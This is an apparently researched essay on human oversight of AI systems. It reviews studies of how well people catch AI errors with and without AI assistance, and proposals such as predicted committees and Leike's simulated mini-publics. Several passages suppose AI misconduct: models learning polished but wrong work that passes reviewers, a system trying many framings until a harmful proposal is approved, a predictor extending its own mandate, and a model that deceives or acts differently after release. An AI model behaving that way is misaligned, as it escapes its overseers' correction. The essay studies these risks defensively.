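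These averages may underestimate what people could do with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and finds that most of the studies gave participants no chance to learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. There is tentative evidence that studies with such feedback had better results. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The studies differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't prove that feedback was the cause. Still, a developer could cheaply train its checkers on cases with known flaws and tell them which flaws they missed.

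On a question of standards, such as whether the board paragraph should carry a caveat, an answer is accurate only if it matches what the people in charge decide. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences.

The accuracy results still matter in contested cases, because someone deciding about the caveat needs to know how shaky the 50 percent figure is. If an AI summary describes the figure as well supported, the person may apply the standard they intended and still reach a verdict they would reject if they knew the facts.

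### Judging an answer one has already seen

Checkers usually see an AI system's answer before they evaluate it, and they often know that the system is normally right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people judge answers under these conditions.

In the first study, 192 people answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned a language model, then answered again. The model's original answers were right on three of each person's four questions. The conversations raised participants' accuracy from 55 to 71 percent, but anyone who had accepted all the model's original answers would have scored 75 percent.

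Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Reading them made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those participants moved less towards the model's answer and did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

Some people caught the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. A more capable model might be wrong without contradicting itself, which would make its mistakes harder to catch this way.

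The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75 percent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73 percent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

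The participants weren't experts, and both models are now old. Real checkers might know far more about their subject, but they would also be checking far more capable systems. Looking something up also doesn't make a check independent if people mostly find what they expect.

### Approval without correctness

If a developer trains a model on human checkers' approval, the checkers' blind spots affect what the model learns. Suppose 10 of every 100 research reports by an AI system contain a serious error, and the checkers notice six of these and miss four. Training on their verdicts could remove the six. The approval rate would then rise from 94 to 100 percent, although four reports in every 100 would still contain a serious error. If the model also learned that a certain kind of polished but mistaken argument always passed, the number of flawed reports could rise from four to eight without changing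 the approval rate.

Reviewers miss errors in human researchers' work too. But training optimises an AI system for approval more directly than a career optimises a person, and the system may make kinds of mistakes that reviewers have never seen. It can also produce so much work that reviewers have to rush. In many fields, later results expose the errors that reviewers miss. Safety research has less of this protection, because a developer can't safely give a powerful model real power to see whether the model would abuse it.

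Even a reviewer who assesses every report correctly can draw the wrong conclusion from all of them together. For example, ten studies by AI agents might each find that the next model is safe. If each study had a 20 percent chance of missing a real problem and the studies were independent, the chance of all ten missing it would be about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 10 percent chance of being false, and would all miss the problem if it were false, that chance is at least 10 percent. Each report may look sound on its own, so the reviewer has to notice what they have in common, and an AI system that summarises them may rely on the same assumption.

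People would strongly influence this kind of training, because the model learns to satisfy them. But it might learn to produce work that looks right to a busy reviewer, a standard none of them would have chosen.

### Which kinds of help work

Human checks can improve on an AI's accuracy when people judge the cases where the AI is least confident. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker got 87.7 percent right, and the majority vote of several people got 80.6 percent right. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it got only 60.5 percent right, compared with 71.3 percent for the human majority. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

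The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's verdict and reasoning helped a lot when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Shah and colleagues had warned that a persuasive explanation might lead people to always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of involving people. Showing two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt.

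Only one kind of assistance helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong. It showed people the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not the AI's interpretation of them. When people with this help judged the difficult sentences, again by majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

The benefit didn't last. In a later round with the same pool of people, now more practiced, unaided individuals improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set of sentences. On the difficult ones, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people do worse. Dividing the work between people and AI still helped.

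Two later studies tried to extend these gains to other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions from nine sources, on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. Dividing the questions between people and GPT-5-mini according to confidence gave 69.3 percent accuracy, compared with 68.9 percent for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

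Xu and colleagues also split difficult questions into smaller parts and gave people the parts where the model was unsure. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

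*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports the largest of these studies, with 416 people and 3,957 items. People and models were about equally accurate, at 62.5 and 65.3 percent, but they often made different mistakes. Choosing the right answer whenever they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78.0 percent. Human errors also correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than the errors of two models from different companies did with each other (0.60). So a human check adds information that a second AI judge doesn't.

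Assistance removed much of that advantage. Without help, people correctly answered 36.7 percent of the items that Claude Sonnet got wrong. The figure fell to 20.6 percent when they first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. Results were similar when Gemini divided up the task and filled in the parts it was confident about. People also became less likely to recognise an unsafe plan by an AI agent. Their accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and to 84.9 percent with Gemini's.

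The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, for four kinds of help. The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| What people saw | Study | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and quotations | Jain and colleagues | +8.0 | +2.5 (not significant) |
| The two likeliest answers, with explanations | Xu and colleagues | +17.4 | +5.3 (not significant) |
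| Three candidate answers, with reasons | *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | +7.3 | −16.1 |
| Smaller questions, many already answered | *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | +11.5 | −14.4 |

The last column matters most for oversight, because a check is useful only where the AI is wrong. None of the four produced a clear gain there. An average over all items can hide a loss on the items the AI gets wrong. In the last row, people's overall accuracy rose by 2 points even though they corrected about 40 percent fewer of the model's errors.

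### What an effective check needs

A checker needs the raw evidence, not only an AI system's account of it. Checkers can't read long transcripts in full, since a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or about 50 hours of reading at an ordinary speed. An AI system will have to find the relevant passages, but it can pass them on without a verdict, as in Jain and colleagues' most successful version. Their software also guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page it cited, so people didn't have to rely on the model for that. The METR investigators' trouble with isolated passages suggests that checkers should also be able to open the surrounding text. They should also see some passages that no model chose.

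A human checker should reach a verdict before seeing the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls this a promising method that still needs testing on AI oversight, and Meta already has the first reviewer of its customer-service conversations work this way. Checkers can still be swayed afterwards. Recchia and colleagues' participants all recorded a first guess, then moved a long way towards the model's answer. But if the developer keeps both verdicts, it can measure how far the AI swayed the checkers and have someone else review the cases where they changed their minds.

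Whether a person's first verdict or their revised one should count depends on the question. On hard questions of fact, the first guess may be little better than chance, as it was in Recchia and colleagues' first study, so people should be free to revise it when they see better evidence. On questions of standards, people have less reason to let the AI's opinion change their verdict, unless it points to a fact or consequence they overlooked.

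Both steps take time, so longer checks mean fewer of them. With 1,000 hours available, people could spend an hour on each of 1,000 transcripts or read 20 long ones from beginning to end. A thousand clean checks would put the failure rate below about 0.3 percent, but only for failures that someone can notice in an hour. Twenty thorough readings could reveal subtler failures, but finding none would only put their rate below 14 percent. A sensible plan would probably include some of each. But more time doesn't guarantee better judgment. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers did no better than the model even with twenty minutes of research per question, and in the largest complementarity study, people often took much longer with assistance without becoming more accurate.

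Finally, the checker needs the power to overturn the AI's verdict. People formally made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, so the formal right is evidently not enough. Disagreeing has to be as easy as agreeing, and reversals have to be reflected in the next model's training data. The METR and Redwood investigators could publish their conclusions, but OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem were outside the scope of their work.

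A developer can test whether its checks meet these conditions by giving checkers cases the AI is known to have gotten wrong and counting how many they correct with and without assistance. For questions of standards, it can run the swap test on a single check by having two groups who disagree about caveats judge the same paragraphs, first unaided and then with the AI's help. If the help brings their verdicts closer together without giving them new facts, the AI's standards are replacing theirs.

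## Whether predicted human judgment can replace the real thing

Asking people takes time and money, and their verdicts are sometimes worse than an AI system's. If an AI overseer could accurately predict what people would decide, it could act on the prediction, and asking them would not obviously add anything.

### The predicted committee

In a 2025 online exchange about Jain and colleagues' work on combining human and AI judgment, a critic put this argument to some of the team. Suppose a committee has to review an AI system's proposals. The committee is a physical system, so an AI system good enough at predicting physical systems can work out what the committee would say about a given proposal at a given time. It can then treat the predicted verdict as feedback before any important decision, and if the prediction is accurate, the committee doesn't need to meet.

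The definition of human influence partly supports this argument. Influence depends on how the verdicts would change if people judged differently, so a committee can have influence without meeting. If the predicted committee rejects a board paragraph that lacks a caveat exactly when the real committee would, the real committee has complete influence over those verdicts.

A record of accurate predictions doesn't prove that people have this influence, because a model's default answer may happen to agree with the committee's. People have influence only if the predictions depend on evidence about those particular people.

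The critic also thought prediction might be safer, because control by people in the physical world is more exposed to manipulation. This seems doubtful. Suppose the predicted committee would wrongly approve a harmful proposal in 1 percent of the ways of presenting it. A system that tried 300 random presentations would have a 95 percent chance of finding one that worked, and the real committee would never learn of the other attempts.

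Jain's co-authors replied by asking how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. They accepted that people could do less once tests had shown a system predicted their judgments well. But they wanted some human input to continue, because values change and systems can drift. They added that a system that predicted people perfectly might still deceive them, or behave differently after release than it did in training.

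### Cases nobody has decided

The only way to confirm a prediction of human judgment is to ask the people and compare. A developer can do this for familiar cases, but human judgment is needed most in new kinds of cases. Suppose an assistant starts negotiating prices with other companies' assistants, and a human committee has to decide whether it may bluff. A predictor that matched the committee's decisions in 990 of 1,000 earlier cases might have no relevant training data, and its score wouldn't show this.

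Li and colleagues cite evidence that good test results can mislead in this way. Predictors that do equally well on data resembling their training data can behave differently under stress tests. In other experiments, AI agents could still find their way around after their surroundings changed, but they pursued something that had only accompanied the reward during training. Similarly, a predictor might learn that the committee dislikes unsupported percentages, when its members object to misleading a board. It would then correctly predict their objection to the 50 percent figure in the cloud-computing paragraph, but miss their objection to an equally misleading promise that is vague and contains no number.

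A predictor could refer cases to people whenever its predictions are uncertain. Li and colleagues mention the Off-Switch Game, a mathematical model in which a robot can choose to let a person switch it off. If the robot is uncertain whether its action serves the person's goal, and the person judges correctly, leaving the person in control is the better choice.

Some invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the quality of the prediction. Say an action that serves people's goal is worth 1, an action that doesn't costs 5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the chance that the action serves the goal is 90 percent, acting without asking is worth

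0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4

on average. Asking people who always judge correctly is worth 0.9, because they stop the harmful tenth. If they judge wrongly 5 percent of the time, asking is still worth 0.83.

At 99 percent, acting is worth 0.94. Asking people who make no mistakes is worth 0.99, but asking people who are wrong 5 percent of the time is worth 0.938, slightly less than acting. So the critic is right that a good enough predictor can do better without consulting people, even if consulting them takes no time or effort.

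That holds only if the predictor's confidence is justified. If it reports 99 percent when the true chance is 90 percent, it will act without consulting people and get 0.4 instead of 0.83. Xu and colleagues found that a model's confidence poorly predicted which questions people would answer better, so consulting people only when the model is uncertain could easily miss the cases where they would help. Developers would also have to consult people on a random share of the cases where the predictor was confident.

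### Standards that change

A predictor that passed every test could still go out of date. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea, which was the same both times. The participants didn't know it would be repeated.

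The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a change small enough to be chance. Individual scores were much less steady, with a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score exactly. A researcher's score would have had to move by about 4.4 points for us to be confident that their opinion had changed.

Between rounds, the team fitted an AI judge to the first ratings and used it to choose the ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones. But ratings of the one idea that each participant saw in both rounds rose by more than that. When the team subtracted each participant's change in rating for that idea, the estimated gain fell to −0.16. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning to human judgment at one point in time brought only a temporary improvement. The 95 percent interval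 for the corrected estimate runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is also possible. With only one repeated idea per person, the experiment couldn't show which explanation is right.

The participants' priorities were steadier than their scores. The weight they gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities didn't change significantly between rounds. What a predictor learns about people's priorities might therefore stay fairly accurate over time, and the predictor might mainly need correcting for how strict people are at the moment.

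Moral choices seem to be unstable too. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Their analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session.

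When people saw the same pair again, they changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more tradeoffs. The researchers also trained a model on each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and apparent decision rules were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were stable in both respects. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as people made more choices after the training data ended.

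Some of these errors may come from inconsistency in people's own answers. If someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time and departs from it at random, no predictor can match more than 80 percent of their answers.

Deciding which changes a predictor should follow is harder. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They might have been taking shortcuts because they were tired, which would make their earlier answers the better guide, or they might have worked out what mattered to them, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell which from the choices alone, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons. Collecting more choices would average out random slips, but tiredness can push answers in one direction as consistently as a change of mind. An overseer could also show someone two of their conflicting answers and ask which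 one they stand by, but that means consulting the person again.

Both studies lasted only weeks, while a developer might use the same predictor for years. Suppose people permanently change their minds about 5 percent of the remaining contested cases each year. A frozen predictor that started out perfect would match them on 77 percent of cases after five years. But the people in charge would have no influence from the day it was frozen, because their decisions could not change its predictions.

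| Predictor | Matches people at first | Would differ if the original people had judged differently | Follows later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model whose default happens to agree | Yes | No | No |
| Model trained on human decisions, then frozen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that keeps learning from new human decisions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Frozen anchor sets go out of date just as the frozen model does, so a predictor needs fresh evidence about people to keep predicting their judgments accurately.

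A predictor might detect a change in public opinion from what people write or complain about, without needing evidence from a committee. But people who rarely write or complain would then have little influence. And if people's views increasingly come from AI systems, a predictor that tracks those views may partly be tracking other models.

### Considered values and actual verdicts

Doing whatever people say each time would also serve them badly. If a participant in the kidney study favoured the same patient nine times out of ten, a system that acted on the one exception would probably not be respecting their values. A predictor that combined all ten answers would do better than asking the participant once more. People also misread evidence and defer to confident AI systems, so they may not stand by a hurried verdict the next day.

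Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes the most ambitious proposal for serving people's considered values. An extremely advanced AI system would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves perfectly. It would act on these wishes to the extent that most people's wishes agreed. Yudkowsky intends this only for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a system with such a complicated target.

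Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives an argument for the proposal. If the ancient Greeks had built a powerful AI system around their own values, they might have doomed every later generation to live by them. Even if they had known that people change their minds, telling the system to do "what is right" wouldn't have helped, because a computer needs a question it can compute. People today are in a similar position, since after more discussion they might want to adjust even their definition of liberal democratic values.

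This is a good reason not to freeze present opinions, but it makes the problem of evidence worse. A developer can test a prediction about tomorrow's committee meeting by holding the meeting, but nobody can assemble the people its members would become after unlimited reflection. Their conclusions might also depend on which arguments they heard first or which books they read, so whoever designs the imagined reflection, whether a person or a model, has some influence over its result.

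One partial test is to give people more facts, more time and the best opposing arguments, then ask whether they accept the system's verdict. Jain's co-authors argued that an action doesn't match human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions. If a person would withdraw a decision the next day, a system that overrides it is probably serving that person. But if the person still holds to the decision after a careful second look, overriding it replaces their judgment with the system's theory of what they value.

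### Who may set the goal

Li and colleagues would not let a predictor set or revise an AI system's goal, even if it were always right, including about changes that hadn't happened yet. They reserve this for the *principal*, the person or institution with recognised authority to do it. A model can help find out what the principal already intends, because that is a matter of information, but adopting a new goal is a decision that only the principal has the standing to make. By the same reasoning, a company must still hold a shareholder vote even when everyone knows how it will go.

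The principal can still delegate much of the work. Li and colleagues would let AI systems carry out routine checks, analyse possible goals and give advice. A company's directors could authorise a predictor to settle questions about caveats for a year. They would keep their authority as long as they could withdraw the permission, but would lose that authority if the predictor could extend its own mandate on the grounds that they would have agreed.

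This argument is about legitimacy, so measuring accuracy cannot confirm or refute it. Someone who cares only whether the verdicts match human values could reject it. Li and colleagues assume that the AI system serves human purposes, and they leave society to judge whether the principal's own standard is legitimate.

Voters can remove a minister who makes a bad decision, but if the government acts on a prediction of what the minister would have decided, it is much less clear whom they should hold responsible. Requiring someone to sign off on the decision doesn't solve this by itself. Li and colleagues warn that people who must sign off on decisions without enough evidence, time or power can be blamed for things they didn't control.

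Writers on democracy have reached similar conclusions. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions but can be useful in the wider public debate through which people find information and hold leaders to account. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) holds that democratic legitimacy depends on accountable human decisions, and recommends that AI tools for public debate let people trace each output to its sources.

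The EU AI Act will require actual people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Under *Article 14*, these overseers must be able to monitor the systems in use, override their outputs and stop them. The rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

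### Extending a sample of human deliberation

Jan Leike, who had earlier proposed recursive reward modelling with colleagues, suggested in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023) that people deliberate on a sample of value questions and that models be trained to extend the results to the rest. This approach would fall between consulting people about everything and replacing them with predictions.

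His starting point is the *mini-public*, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. Running a reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000 each, a million questions would cost $200 billion. Leike therefore proposes four steps:

1. The developer collects questions on which reasonable people disagree even when they have the same facts, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion.
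2. People from varied backgrounds discuss a sample of these questions, and the developer records the discussions. AI assistants gather the relevant facts, so that the participants can concentrate on values. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views.
3. The developer trains a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's background.
4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds debate it. A vote or a search for compromise then turns the debate into an answer.

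Leike imagines a button in ChatGPT for objecting to an answer. Pressing it would start a simulated debate, which the user could read or join. If the debate went against ChatGPT's answer, the case could go to human reviewers and then into ChatGPT's training.

Leike wants developers to keep checking some of the simulated results with real people. He thinks the most relevant test is whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones, though this test is also the most expensive. Such checks work well only if the simulated backgrounds belong to real people who could join a real debate.

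As moral views change, developers would repeat the human discussions and retrain the model. Leike presents the plan as a step towards coherent extrapolated volition, but the simulated participants aren't meant to develop moral views ahead of real people. He accepts the drawback that this would limit moral progress to the pace at which people make it.

He writes that people should always be involved in important decisions and that the simulation shouldn't replace democratic institutions. He also lists weaknesses that resemble Li and colleagues' concerns. When a simulated debate leads to a bad decision, developers can correct the system, but nobody can be held responsible. Most people would never take part in the process, and it would depend on technology few of them understand.

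How much influence people would have depends on what the copies learn. Leike acknowledges that people who took part in the recorded discussions would have far more influence than anyone else. A copy might also fall back on stereotypes about people with a given background that it learned from its original training text, and then the verdict would come from the model. Leike suggests repeating a debate with a different mix of backgrounds to see whether the result changes. That would test how much the mix matters, but not whether the copies answer as real people would.

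To apply the swap test, a developer could record discussions among two groups of people with similar backgrounds but opposite views about caveats, then train a separate simulation on each group's discussions. If the two simulations gave the same answers to new questions about caveats, the recorded discussions would not be influencing those answers, however realistic the simulated debates sounded.

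Later researchers have taken up parts of the idea. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes language models as "proxy citizens" that could answer questions nobody had asked the people they represent, forecast votes on new proposals or fill gaps in participation. But *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) concludes that its results count against letting simulated participants replace the public in policy decisions. That conclusion agrees with Leike's warning about important decisions, but he also wanted simulated debates to settle a very large number of small ones.

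The objection button may be the easiest part of the proposal to defend, because the simulated debate selects cases for people to review. If the debate wrongly favored the user, reviewers would lose some time. If it wrongly favored ChatGPT, reviewers would never see a valid objection, but people could measure how often this happened by reviewing a random sample of rejected objections.
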